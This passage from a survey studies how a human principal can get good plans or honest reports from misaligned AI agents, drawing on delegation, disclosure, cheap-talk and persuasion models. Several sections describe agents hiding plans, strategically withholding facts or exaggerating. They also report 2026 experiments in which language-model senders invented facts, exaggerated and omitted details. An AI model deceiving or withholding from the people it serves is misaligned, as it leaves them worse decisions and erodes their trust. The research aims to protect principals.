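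All of this assumes that the agent collects its plans before proposing one. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) covers plans that arrive over *n* rounds and lapse unless the agent proposes them at once. The agent then has a reason to pass up plans that are good for the human while it waits for one that it prefers and she would still accept. In some cases, no rule for accepting plans gives her more than a fraction of order 1/*n* of what she could get by searching herself under the same conditions. She can always get at least 1/*n* of that amount by accepting plans only from the round with the highest expected value.

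Setting a threshold also requires knowledge of the distribution, which she may not have. If she knows nothing about it, any threshold might exclude every plan the agent has, but without a threshold she might get the worst one. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* that, with one agent, no rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee any fixed fraction of the first-best. A second agent can partly make up for what she doesn't know.

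### Competing to be chosen

*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) extends the model to *n* agents, each with at least two plans of its own. The principal first commits to a rule. Each agent then sees its own plans and proposes at most one, and the principal takes the best proposal that her rule permits. The winning agent gets its own value for the plan, which is always positive, and the others get nothing. An agent never proposes a plan if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and better for one of them. In the complete-information version, the agents also see each other's plans, but the principal does not.

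The following made-up example has two agents.

| Plan held by | Value to the principal | Value to that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Agent 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Agent 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 |

If agent 1 is alone and the principal accepts anything, it proposes its favourite plan, which is worth 3 to her. If agent 2 competes and both agents propose their favourites, she chooses agent 1's plan because agent 2's is worth only 2 to her, and agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 2 would do better to propose the plan worth 6 to her. Agent 1 then has to offer her more than 6. It proposes the plan worth 7 to her, which earns it 2, because the plan worth 8 would earn it only 1. The principal gets 7 in every Nash equilibrium.

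She would get the first-best with a threshold of 8, as the energy manager did in the first section, but nothing with a threshold of 9. To get the 8 she has to know where to set the threshold, whereas she can take the 7 without knowing anything about the agents' plans.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove the general result behind the 7 in the example. Each agent has a best plan for the principal, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the values of these plans from highest to lowest. With complete information and no threshold, the winning plan is worth at least *X*₂ in every equilibrium. If it were worth less, at least one losing agent would have a better plan and could win by proposing it. In the example, *X*₂ is 6, and agent 1 has no plan worth between 6 and 7.

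Agents may also randomise, so the proof has to rule out an equilibrium in which two agents each win some of the time. The weakest proposal that either of them makes always loses to the other agent's proposals, so the agent making it would do better by never making it.

Adding a threshold τ works like a reserve price in an auction. The principal gets at least *X*₂ if *X*₂ clears the threshold, at least τ if only *X*₁ does, and nothing if neither does. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

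E[*X*₂; *X*₂ ≥ τ] + τ × P(*X*₁ ≥ τ > *X*₂),

where the first term counts *X*₂ only in the cases where it clears τ.

The rule for breaking ties can affect which plans the agents propose. Suppose two agents each have one plan worth 6 to the principal and 1 to themselves, and another worth 2 to her and 3 to themselves. If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, both can offer the plan worth 2 to her. Each then expects 1.5, and switching to the plan she prefers would earn it only 1. If she announces that agent 1 wins all ties, agent 2 would get nothing by matching a bad offer, so it offers the plan worth 6 to her, and agent 1 has to match it to win. Hajiaghayi and colleagues require a fixed rule for this reason.

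The result also depends on agent 2 continuing to make an offer that never wins. In the first example, agent 1 would go back to the plan worth 3 if agent 2 offered its plan worth 6 less than a third of the time. Agent 2 loses either way, so it gains nothing by offering that plan. The effort of preparing a serious proposal, even if small, could therefore weaken the competition. An agreement between the agents could also weaken it, as a later section discusses.

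Hajiaghayi and colleagues also argue that no other procedure does better than taking the best of one permitted proposal from each agent. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that an agent with a better plan than the winner's could have won by proposing it, and this is not true of some procedures. For example, the principal could ask agent 2 what agent 1 is holding back. Agent 2 can see agent 1's plans and is going to lose anyway, so it loses nothing by telling her about the 8. If she is free to adopt a plan that its owner did not propose, there is an equilibrium in which she gets the first-best without knowing any distribution. The next section covers when competing agents disclose such facts.

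### How much the principal can lose

If the principal knows the distributions of the agents' plans, she can always secure half the first-best with several agents, as she can with one. She sets the threshold she would use for a single agent that held everyone's plans. The real agents serve her at least as well as that agent would, because whichever of them holds the plan it would have proposed will propose that plan or one that is no worse for her, and she can still choose a better proposal from someone else. By the same argument, dividing a given amount of search among several agents never hurts her, provided that she can read all the proposals.

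No rule can guarantee her more than half of what she would average with the agents' knowledge. Suppose one agent's plans are always better for her than everyone else's, so she always chooses its proposal. Its safe plan is worth 1 to her and 10 to the agent. Its long shot is worth 5 to the agent, and its value to her is 100 with probability 0.01 and about 0.01 otherwise. If her rule permits the safe plan, the agent always proposes it and she gets 1. If her rule forbids it, the agent proposes the long shot and she averages about 1.01. If she knew what the agent knows, she would take the long shot when it would pay off and the safe plan otherwise, and would average 1.99.

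A dominant agent is a more serious problem when the principal doesn't know the distributions, and adding more weak agents does not help. Suppose her values lie between 0 and *L*, and the dominant agent has one plan worth nearly *L* to her and another worth nearly 0 that it prefers. It proposes the bad plan and wins. She cannot safely exclude bad plans, because in another case they might be all that anyone has. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that her loss can be arbitrarily close to *L* under any rule that doesn't use the distributions, even in the best equilibrium.

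The prospects are better when the agents are symmetric, meaning that they hold equally many plans, all drawn from the same distribution. The paper's example is a funding agency that draws up a shortlist of researchers with similar publication records. With *n* symmetric agents who see each other's plans, the expected loss is at most

*L*(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1).

This is half of *L* for two agents and falls towards *L*/e, or about 0.37*L*, as the number of agents grows. The printed theorem covers only the best equilibrium, but the proof covers all of them. The bound comes from the expected gap between *X*₁ and *X*₂, which is widest when each agent's best plan is worth *L* with probability 1/*n* and nothing otherwise. The principal then does badly whenever exactly one agent has a good plan, because no other agent's offer forces that agent to propose it. With many agents, the first-best in this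 case is about 0.63*L*, and the principal can count on only 0.26*L*, or about 42 per cent of the first-best. Symmetry alone therefore guarantees her less than a well-chosen threshold would.

For less extreme distributions, the gap closes as agents have more plans. This includes distributions with a monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that exceptionally high values are no more common than under an exponential distribution. When each agent has *k* plans with values uniform between 0 and 1, the principal loses at most about 1.15/*k*. A second bound, about 3.46/(*k*(*n* + 1)) for *n* agents, applies when higher values are at least as likely as lower ones, as they are under the uniform distribution. This bound also falls as the number of agents grows. With ten agents and ten uniform plans each, the principal would lose at most about 0.03 from a first-best of 0.99.

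### When agents cannot see each other's plans

An agent that knows only the distribution of its rivals' plans has to guess how good an offer it must beat. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare the agent to a bidder in a first-price auction, who bids less than the item is worth to him and accepts a greater risk of losing. Similarly, the agent may propose a plan that the human will probably reject, because the agent would gain so much if the human chose it.

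In the worst case, every agent proposes whichever of its plans is worst for the principal. Suppose that two agents have ten plans each, with values to her that are uniform between 0 and 1, and that agent 2 always proposes its worst plan for her. If agent 1 proposes a plan worth 0.5 to her, it wins almost every time, while a plan worth 0.05 wins about 40 per cent of the time. Hajiaghayi and colleagues choose the agents' interests so that a plan that wins with probability *W* against such a rival is worth 1/*W*² to the agent proposing it. The first plan is then worth about 1 to agent 1 and the second about 6.2, so agent 1 prefers the second, which has an expected payoff of about 2.5 rather than 1. The expected payoff is always 1/*W*, and plans that are worse for the principal win less often, so agent 1's best reply is to propose its worst plan for her. The same is true of agent 2, so this is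 a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

The table gives the principal's expected payoff in this example under different arrangements. In each row, the agents prefer the plans that are worse for her.

| Arrangement | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| First-best | 0.95 |
| One agent holds all twenty plans, no threshold | 0.05 |
| Two agents see each other's plans, no threshold | At least 0.87 |
| Two agents see only their own plans, no threshold | 0.13 in the equilibrium above |
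| Threshold of 0.86, whatever the agents see | At least 0.82 |

Without a threshold, competition helps the human a lot when the agents can see each other's plans, but very little in this equilibrium when they cannot. Giving the agents more plans makes the equilibrium worse for her, because the worst of a hundred plans is usually worse than the worst of ten. The interests in the example are extreme, since a plan's value to the agent grows without limit as its value to her approaches zero. The example shows that symmetry alone doesn't guarantee her a good outcome, but it doesn't suggest that outcomes this bad are typical.

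The threshold in the last row works because there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty plans is worth 0.86 or more, and an agent that has such a plan will propose it, since nothing else can win. Competition isn't needed, because the same threshold would guarantee the same payoff with a single agent that held all twenty plans. For uniform values and many similar distributions, the guarantee approaches the first-best as the total number of plans grows, although the rate printed in the paper is faster than its proof supports. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) extended this kind of result to symmetric agents whose plans need not all come from one distribution. There too, the fraction of the first-best secured tends to 1 as the number of agents increases, but the principal still needs to know the distributions.

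If she does not know them, the most favourable result concerns plans whose values to her and to the agent are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She gets the first-best if every agent proposes the plan that is best for her. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that this is an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a fixed amount by changing its strategy alone. The bound on that gain is about 0.39 when there are many agents.

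That bound tells us little, because an agent's expected payoff in this arrangement is only 1/(2*n*), or 0.05 with ten agents. It wins one time in *n*, with a plan worth one half to it on average. A direct calculation is more informative. If the others propose their best plans for the principal, a plan worth *x* to her wins with probability *x*^(*k*(*n*−1)). The expected payoffs from proposing each of an agent's *k* plans then add up to less than 1/(2(*n* − 1)), or about 0.056 with ten agents. The agent can propose only one of them, so changing strategy would gain it less than 0.006. When an agent's interests are unrelated to the principal's and it faces many rivals, it has little reason to depart from the plan that she would choose. The worst-plans equilibrium requires interests that strongly conflict with hers.

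### The cost of reading and checking proposals

So far, reading proposals has taken the principal no time. With more agents she has more to read, but the agents can search at the same time. In an example from Hajiaghayi and colleagues, each solution takes five minutes to find. One agent looking for ten solutions needs 50 minutes, and the principal then reads one proposal. Five agents who each look for two solutions need 10 minutes, and she then reads five proposals. The five agents are quicker overall if she takes less than ten minutes to read a proposal.

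If she has time to read only *B* of the *n* proposals, she can pick *B* of them at random and take the best. When the agents see each other's plans, this guarantees her a plan at least as good as the best plan of the agent ranked *n* − *B* + 2, for any *B* from 2 to *n*. Suppose that five agents' best plans are worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 2 to her. If she reads all five proposals, she gets at least 9. If she reads three, the guarantee falls to 4, and if she reads two, to 2. The guarantee falls because an agent with a weak proposal can win when she doesn't read the stronger ones, so more of the agents can offer plans that suit themselves and still have a chance of being chosen. A principal who knew something about the agents could read the more promising proposals first instead of picking at random.

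The human may also be unable to tell what a proposal is worth by reading it. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single agent but lets it lie about a plan's value. The principal knows the distribution of each plan's value and can adopt any plan without inspection or inspect it first at a cost.

Suppose that one of a hundred plans is worth 100 to the human and the rest are worthless, that she can't tell which is the good one without inspecting them, and that each inspection costs 5. Without the agent, her first inspection has a 1 per cent chance of finding the good plan, and searching until she finds it would cost about 250 on average. She would do better to adopt a plan at random, which is worth 1 on average. With the agent, she can promise to inspect whatever it proposes and adopt the plan only if it is worth 100. The agent then gains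 nothing from proposing a worthless plan, so it proposes the good one and she ends up with 95.

The human's promise to inspect has to be binding, because once she expects the agent to propose the good plan, she expects to gain 5 by skipping the inspection. An agent that foresees this can propose whatever it likes.

When inspection is very expensive, she may do better to adopt the plan with the highest expected value unchecked. Neither method works in every case, but if consulting the agent is free, the better of the two always gives her at least a third of what the best possible rule would give. This holds because no rule can give her more than the highest expected value of any single plan plus the expected value of the best plan net of its inspection cost. Adopting a plan unchecked secures the first amount, and a threshold with one inspection secures half of the second, by the prophet inequality.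 If all inspections cost the same, the guarantee improves from a third to a half. However, no rule can secure a fixed fraction of the first-best here.

Search can also be costly. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) uses the example of a firm that asks a recruitment agency to find a candidate, where each interview costs money. If the firm and the agency both bear the cost of every interview, the firm may be unable to secure any fixed fraction of what it would get by searching for itself. It can secure a fixed fraction if it decides in advance how to split the cost of each interview. The firm can then steer the search without paying for results, by paying most of the cost of interviewing promising candidates and leaving the agency to pay for the others.

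### Learning the threshold over repeated choices

A principal who doesn't know the distribution might try to learn it by repeating the choice many times. In *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024), she faces one agent with a fixed set of plans and announces a new threshold in each of *T* rounds. Her regret is the total she loses compared with using the best rule from the start against an agent that does not plan ahead. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, her average loss per round approaches zero as *T* grows.

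She learns quickly against an agent that considers only the current round. If each plan's value stays the same, her regret grows no faster than log log *T*, which barely increases with *T*. With agent 1 from the earlier example, she could start with a threshold of 5 and receive the plan worth 7. She could then try 9, which would bring no proposal, and then 7.5, which would bring the plan worth 8. If values vary at random from round to round, her regret is of order √(*T* log *T*) under some further conditions, so her average regret per round still approaches zero.

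An agent that plans ahead can exploit her learning. Suppose agent 1 wants her to believe that the plan worth 3 is all it has. It proposes nothing while her threshold is above 3 and waits for her to lower it. If she insists on 8 for *m* rounds and then lowers her threshold to 3, the agent gets nothing in those rounds and 3 in every later one. If it gives in at once, it gets 1 in every round. An agent that discounts each later round by a factor γ will hold out if 3γ^*m* is greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, it holds out if she will insist for only ten rounds, but gives in if she is committed to insisting for eleven.

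She can therefore learn from an impatient agent by reacting slowly to its refusals, if she has some idea of how much it would lose by refusing. The paper's algorithms for such agents use this kind of delay. An agent that values later rounds as much as the present one can hide its plans well enough that her regret grows in proportion to *T* under any learning method, so her average loss never disappears.

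The model of an agent that ignores the future also applies to a series of different agents that have the same kinds of plans and each deal with the principal only once. None of them would gain from a lower threshold later, so none has a reason to hold back a plan she would accept now.

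## When will competing agents reveal what they know?

In the energy example, agent A hid its insulation plan from the factory manager. Suppose B knows about the insulation too. B doesn't care which of A's plans she adopts, so it has no reason to tell her. In the models below, the agents do care what she does. They decide what to tell her without committing to anything in advance, and she then does whatever seems best given her beliefs. Theorists solve these games with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so the results depend on what she concludes from silence or conflicting reports. They also depend on whether she can check what she hears.

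### Facts that the principal can check

Suppose an agent has a test report showing whether its plan is worth 10, 5 or 3 to the principal, with each value equally likely. The agent can show her the report or hide it, but cannot alter it. The more she thinks the plan is worth, the more she spends on it, and the agent's payoff equals her estimate.

If the agent hid every report, she would estimate the plan at 6, the average. An agent with a report of 10 would do better to show it. Silence would then mean 5 or 3, which average 4, so an agent with a report of 5 would show it too. That leaves only the 3, so she treats silence as a 3. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If she valued silence at some *s* above 3, the agent would hide the 3 and show every report above *s*. The hidden reports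 would then average less than *s*, so her estimate would be too high.

Unravelling can happen with only one agent, but it requires a principal who knows that the report exists, knows which way the agent wants to push her and draws the right conclusion from silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary when the principal is this sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally enough when she isn't.

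If a principal treats silence as no news and keeps her estimate at 6, the agent will hide both the 5 and the 3, and so will a second agent that also wants a high estimate. But if the second agent competes for the same budget and wants a low estimate, it will show her the 5 or the 3, and the first agent will show her the 10. She learns everything without having to infer anything. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that sufficiently opposed interests among the agents can make up for her lack of sophistication. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that in every state of the world, at least one sender must want that state known.

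Lobbying over the United States Clean Air Act in 1977 roughly fits this pattern. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, cites an account in which supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health and the environment and almost ignored the economy, while their opponents argued almost entirely about jobs.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling stops early if the agent might have nothing to show. Suppose that no report exists half the time, and that the agent cannot prove when it has none. A silent agent may then have no report, in which case its plan is worth 6 on average, or it may be hiding a report that shows a value of 5 or 3. The principal therefore values a silent agent's plan at 5.2. An agent with a report of 5 prefers to hide it, and an agent with a report of 3 also has its plan valued at 5.2 by staying silent. The agent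 hides a report of 5 whenever the chance that no report exists is above 40 per cent.

Disclosure costs have a similar effect. Suppose the report always exists but showing it costs the agent 2.5. An agent with a 5 would end up with 2.5, less than it would get by staying silent even if she assumed the worst. It therefore stays silent, she values silence at 4, and only an agent with a 10 shows its report. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) note in *Verification Required* that these conditions are common, since checking is costly and many of the relevant facts can't be verified.

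Whether a second agent helps then depends on its goal and on how the principal interprets silence. Suppose a report always exists, and each agent independently has a one-half chance of having found it. The table gives the average squared error of the principal's estimate, which would be 8.7 if she learned nothing.

| Who may hold the report | She reads silence correctly | She ignores silence |
|---|---|---|
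| One agent that wants a high estimate | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Two agents that both want a high estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| One that wants a high estimate and one that wants a low one | 4.3 | 4.3 |

A principal who ignores silence does best with rival agents, but one who draws the right conclusion from it does better with two agents that want the same thing. A good report then has two chances of reaching her, so if neither agent shows one, she can be fairly confident that the plan is bad. With rivals, only one agent would want to show any given report, and half the time that agent doesn't have it.

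### One agent whose word she cannot check

Messages are called cheap talk if nobody can verify them and sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the standard model with one agent. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which a number ω, such as the right amount to spend on a project, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent knows ω, but the principal doesn't. The principal wants to spend exactly ω, the agent wants her to spend ω + *b*, and each loses the square of the difference between the amount she spends and the amount they wanted.

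Let *b* be 0.12. If she believed every report, the agent would say 0.62 when the truth was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.12 from every report, the agent would add 0.24 instead. Exact reports therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium, but vague ones can. Suppose the agent says "low" when ω is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, and she spends the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. An agent that sees ω = 0.26 wants 0.38, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between them. For any lower ω it prefers 0.13, and for any higher ω it prefers 0.63, so it has no reason to lie. Her average squared error is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing.

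With more than two ranges, each has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Their lengths must also add up to 1, so *N* ranges fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or more, the agent can convey nothing. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which she ignores what the agent tells her, so the agent has no reason to say anything useful.

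### Two agents reporting one number

In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a principal consults two agents in turn, and the second hears the first's advice before giving its own. The agents do not reveal everything they know in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. If both are biased in the same direction, the principal gains nothing by consulting both instead of one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps her, and letting the first agent reply to the second may lead them to reveal everything.

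She can do better, at least in theory, if the agents report separately. Suppose both want her to spend more than ω, and she acts on the lower of their two reports. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise her spending by exaggerating, and reporting less than the truth would lower her spending, which it doesn't want. Honest reporting by both agents is therefore an equilibrium.

When the agents are biased in opposite directions, she needs a stranger rule. Suppose one agent wants 0.12 more than ω and the other wants 0.12 less. The first reports 0.6 and the second reports 0.5, and she cannot tell who is lying. If she responds by concluding that ω is 0 and spending nothing, both agents are worse off than if they had told the truth, whichever of them lied, so neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini shows that beliefs of this kind can support full revelation whenever the sizes of the two biases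 add up to no more than half the range of ω.

He also argues that nobody should expect such an equilibrium to occur. In the example, she concludes that ω is 0 although neither agent reported anything close to 0. The definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits this because honest agents never disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe if they do. If she could commit, she could promise to do something that both agents dislike whenever their reports differ. Since she can't, she will carry out the punishment only if she believes that ω is 0.

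Battaglini tests these equilibria by giving each agent a tiny probability of observing a random wrong number. Disagreement can now come from an honest mistake, so Bayes' rule applies when the reports differ. If the mistaken numbers follow the same distribution as the true ones, her best estimate is close to the midpoint of the two reports. An agent that adds 0.1 to its report then raises her spending by about 0.05, so it exaggerates. The rule of acting on the lower report fails for the same reason. Battaglini proves that when agents report a single number, no equilibrium in which both are honest survives this test. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind survives it.

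One reply is that an agent might be more likely to misread ω slightly than to see a number unrelated to the truth, as the test assumes. Theorists have since constructed fully revealing equilibria in which a small disagreement brings only a small punishment, so slight errors do little damage. Battaglini's own reply is to have the agents answer different questions, so that they cannot disagree.

### Asking each agent a different question

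Many decisions have more than one dimension. Suppose the factory manager has to decide how much to spend on heating and how much on lighting. A wants her to overspend on heating but has no bias about lighting, and B is the other way round. She can ask A about lighting and B about heating. Each agent then influences only the amount on which it agrees with her, so both can be honest.

Battaglini (2002), the published version of the paper, proves that something similar is almost always possible, however large the biases are. In a harder example, both agents are biased on both amounts. The right amounts are 4 for heating and 3 for lighting. A wants 2 more for heating and 1 more for lighting, so its ideal decision is (6, 4). B wants 1 more for heating and 2 more for lighting, so its ideal is (5, 5).

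Decisions that A likes equally well lie on a circle centered at (6, 4). One such circle passes through the correct decision, (4, 3). If A could move the decision only along the tangent to the circle at (4, 3), it would choose the correct decision, because that is the point on the tangent it likes best.

The manager achieves this by asking B for twice the heating amount plus the lighting amount. B's honest answer is 11, and the decisions that fit it form A's tangent. She asks A for the heating amount plus twice the lighting amount. A's honest answer is 10, and the decisions that fit it form B's tangent. She solves the two equations to find the one point where the lines cross, which is 4 for heating and 3 for lighting. If A says 13 instead of 10, the equations give 3 for heating and 5 for lighting. This decision is 3.2 from A's ideal, while the honest one is 2.2 away. A gets more lighting,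 which it wants, but loses too much heating. For the same reason, B also answers honestly.

The method depends on the directions of the biases, not their sizes. If A wanted 200 more for heating and 100 more for lighting, its tangent would be the same line. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, because the two tangents then coincide. Because she chose questions on which each agent's best answer was the honest one, she can adopt every recommendation without giving the agents control, though an observer might think they had it.

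The equilibrium also passes Battaglini's test. Any two answers determine a decision, so the manager never faces a contradiction for which Bayes' rule doesn't determine her beliefs. But this assumes that any pair of amounts is possible. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) re-examine the question for sets of possible states of any shape. In the example, if A says 10 and B says 1, the equations give a negative amount for heating. At least one agent must be wrong, and the manager again has to decide what to believe.

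The method is also sensitive to small errors when the biases point in nearly the same direction. If A wants equal increases in lighting and heating, and B wants the increase in lighting to be 1 per cent larger than the increase in heating, the two questions are almost the same. An error of 0.01 in either answer shifts the lighting amount by 1. The theorem still holds, but the manager would need extremely precise answers to benefit from it.

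She must also keep the agents from seeing each other's answers. Suppose B sees A's answer before replying. If A says 14 instead of 10, B's best reply is 14.2 instead of 11. The manager then spends 4.8 on heating and 4.6 on lighting, which both agents prefer to the correct decision. Battaglini shows that answering in turn does no harm if the two biases are at right angles, as they were when each agent was biased on only one amount.

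### Amending a proposal, or only accepting or rejecting it

In the models so far, the principal could choose any action after hearing the agents. Political scientists, who study how legislatures handle bills from committees, call this an open rule. Under a closed rule, she can only accept the proposal or keep the status quo.

Giving up the power to amend can help a principal who has one agent, much as committing to approve drafts unchanged did in the first section. In the earlier example, the agent wants her to spend 0.12 more than ω. If she currently spends nothing, then in one equilibrium under the closed rule she accepts any proposal of 0.48 or more and rejects anything lower. If ω is above 0.36, the agent proposes its own ideal, ω + 0.12. If ω is between 0.12 and 0.36, it proposes 0.48, the lowest amount she would accept. If ω is below 0.12, it prefers to leave spending at 0. When the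 agent proposes 0.48, ω averages 0.24, halfway between 0 and 0.48, so she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

Her average squared error is about 0.025, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium when she can amend the proposal. Under the open rule, she would use an exact proposal to work out ω and then remove the extra 0.12, so the agent keeps its message vague. Under the closed rule she cannot remove it, so the agent can let its proposal depend closely on ω. She gets better information but has to accept decisions biased towards the agent's preference.

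With two opposed agents, the open rule can instead be the better one. Gilligan and Krehbiel compared the rules in 1989 for a committee whose two members had opposite biases. As Battaglini points out, they drew conclusions from an equilibrium that doesn't reveal everything, without proving that no better one exists. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), also by Krishna and Morgan, corrects this, showing that when the members' interests differ, the open rule can be fully efficient but the closed rule never is. Even if the members' reports let the legislature work out the ideal policy, a closed rule may prevent it from choosing that policy.

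When all committee members want the same thing, no rule is fully efficient, but the closed rule, which bars the legislature from amending the committee's bill, conveys more information. The legislature gains more from that information than it loses to the committee's bias. A principal therefore has more reason to keep the power to amend when her agents disagree. When members are opposed, the efficient equilibrium again depends on what she believes when their reports conflict, and critics have found it less plausible than the equilibrium it replaced.

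### Language models as senders

Two studies from 2026 had language models play these games. Each match had one sender and one receiver, so no rival could expose what the sender hid or exaggerated.

Mahmud and colleagues study a game in which a sender makes both checkable and uncheckable claims to a receiver. The sender knows several facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and each one it mentions lowers its payoff. The receiver can check some of the claims, but each check lowers its own payoff and the number of checks is limited. A sender is penalized if a fully reliable check shows that it lied. Five AI models played one another in tournaments in both roles, and those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders switched between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out as the researchers changed what the receiver could check.

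The paper uses an insurance claim to show how unravelling can go wrong even when the receiver is suspicious of silence. The sender reported a lab test but left out the patient's risk factors. The receiver noticed the omission and assumed the risk factors were poor, as unravelling requires. But it associated poor risk factors with more severe complaints, so it assessed the claim too favourably.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested cheap talk with eight models, using the game with ω and *b* described above. They collected 39,569 messages at five levels of bias. In the table, a score of 1 means that the messages revealed ω to within one twentieth of its range, and 0 means that they revealed nothing about it. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its messages.

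| Bias *b* | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Score in that equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. They mostly reported ω + *b*, their preferred spending, and at a bias of 0.01 almost every report was within 0.002 of that number. It made almost no difference whether they were told to be honest or to maximise their own payoff.

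The receiver was a statistical program fitted to the sender's messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. Against such a receiver, vague messages would have given the sender a lower payoff than exact ones, so the result does not show that the models gave up an advantage to be truthful. The study did not test a case where vagueness benefits the sender. When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models could produce vague messages of the right kind, stating a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The formula for the ranges is a textbook result, so the reasoning models may have reproduced it from their training data.

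A human receiver may not subtract the bias from a report. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which people sent more information than the theory predicts and trusted what they heard too much. If a principal takes a report of ω + 0.12 at face value, she chooses the action the agent prefers, and her squared error is 0.014. That is still less than the 0.035 she would expect in the most informative equilibrium, where she interprets every message correctly but the messages are vague. The error from trusting the agent grows with the bias, and above a bias of about 0.29 she would do better to ignore the agent.

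## Can several misaligned agents serve the human as well as one aligned agent?

In the previous section, no agent could commit to honesty, so the principal had to consider what each agent stood to gain from its message. In the models below, each agent or its designer first commits to a rule for what it will tell her. She knows the rule, so she knows how informative each message is. These agents care about what she does even if she ignores them, unlike the proposers who gained only by being chosen.

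### Persuasion by a single agent

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the one-agent version, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender who will learn the state of the world commits to a signalling scheme, which gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver knows the scheme, updates her beliefs from the message by Bayes' rule, and then does what is best for her. Collina and colleagues use the example of a judge who believes that a defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal either way. The lawyer does best by always saying "innocent" when the defendant is innocent and saying it half the time when he is guilty. When the judge hears "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and she acquits if she resolves ties that way. She therefore acquits two thirds of defendants, although she knows that only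 one third are innocent. Her verdicts are right two thirds of the time, the same as if she had convicted everyone.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a receiver can learn from a sender like this. She has to answer *n* yes-or-no questions and wants as many right answers as possible. An AI agent knows the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the agent can obscure each answer separately, as the lawyer did, and its best scheme leaves her with the same score she would get alone. If the answers are related, a message that misleads her about one question can inform her about another. The agent's best scheme still closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one, so she never gets more than one and a half times her unaided score. This is only an upper limit, and she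 may gain nothing. The largest gain the paper constructs is a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26, in a case with six questions.

With several senders, all commit to their schemes simultaneously and the receiver hears every message. If at least two senders reveal everything, no sender can keep her from learning the truth by changing its own scheme, so full revelation is a Nash equilibrium. Worse equilibria may also exist. Ravindran and Cui ruled them out for senders whose interests are exactly opposed, but their condition can hold in the standard model only if the receiver has a different best action in every state. Collina and colleagues replace exact opposition with market alignment.

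### Two advisers with opposite biases

Suppose a doctor must prescribe drug A or drug B. Each is equally likely to be the right one for her patient, and her utility is 1 if she prescribes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Two AI advisers know which drug is right, but the maker of drug A built one and the maker of drug B built the other. Each adviser's utility is the doctor's utility, plus 0.6 if she prescribes its maker's drug and minus 0.6 if she prescribes the other.

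| Right drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If adviser A is alone, it prefers drug A even when drug B is right, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, so it recommends drug A for every patient. The doctor learns nothing and is indifferent between the drugs. The example assumes that she follows the recommendation, and she gets 0.5 on average. The adviser gets 1.1, compared with 1 if it were honest. Adviser B would do the same with drug B.

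Suppose the doctor evaluates both advisers and then uses only the one that gives her the higher expected payoff. If both always recommend their own drug, they are equally useless to her. If she picks adviser A, adviser B gets an average of −0.1. Adviser B would do better to recommend drug A in a tenth of the cases where drug A is right. That raises the doctor's payoff from its advice to 0.55, so she switches to adviser B, which now gets 1.09. Adviser A can win her back by being honest slightly more often, and the two continue to outbid each other in honesty, much as shops undercut each other's prices.

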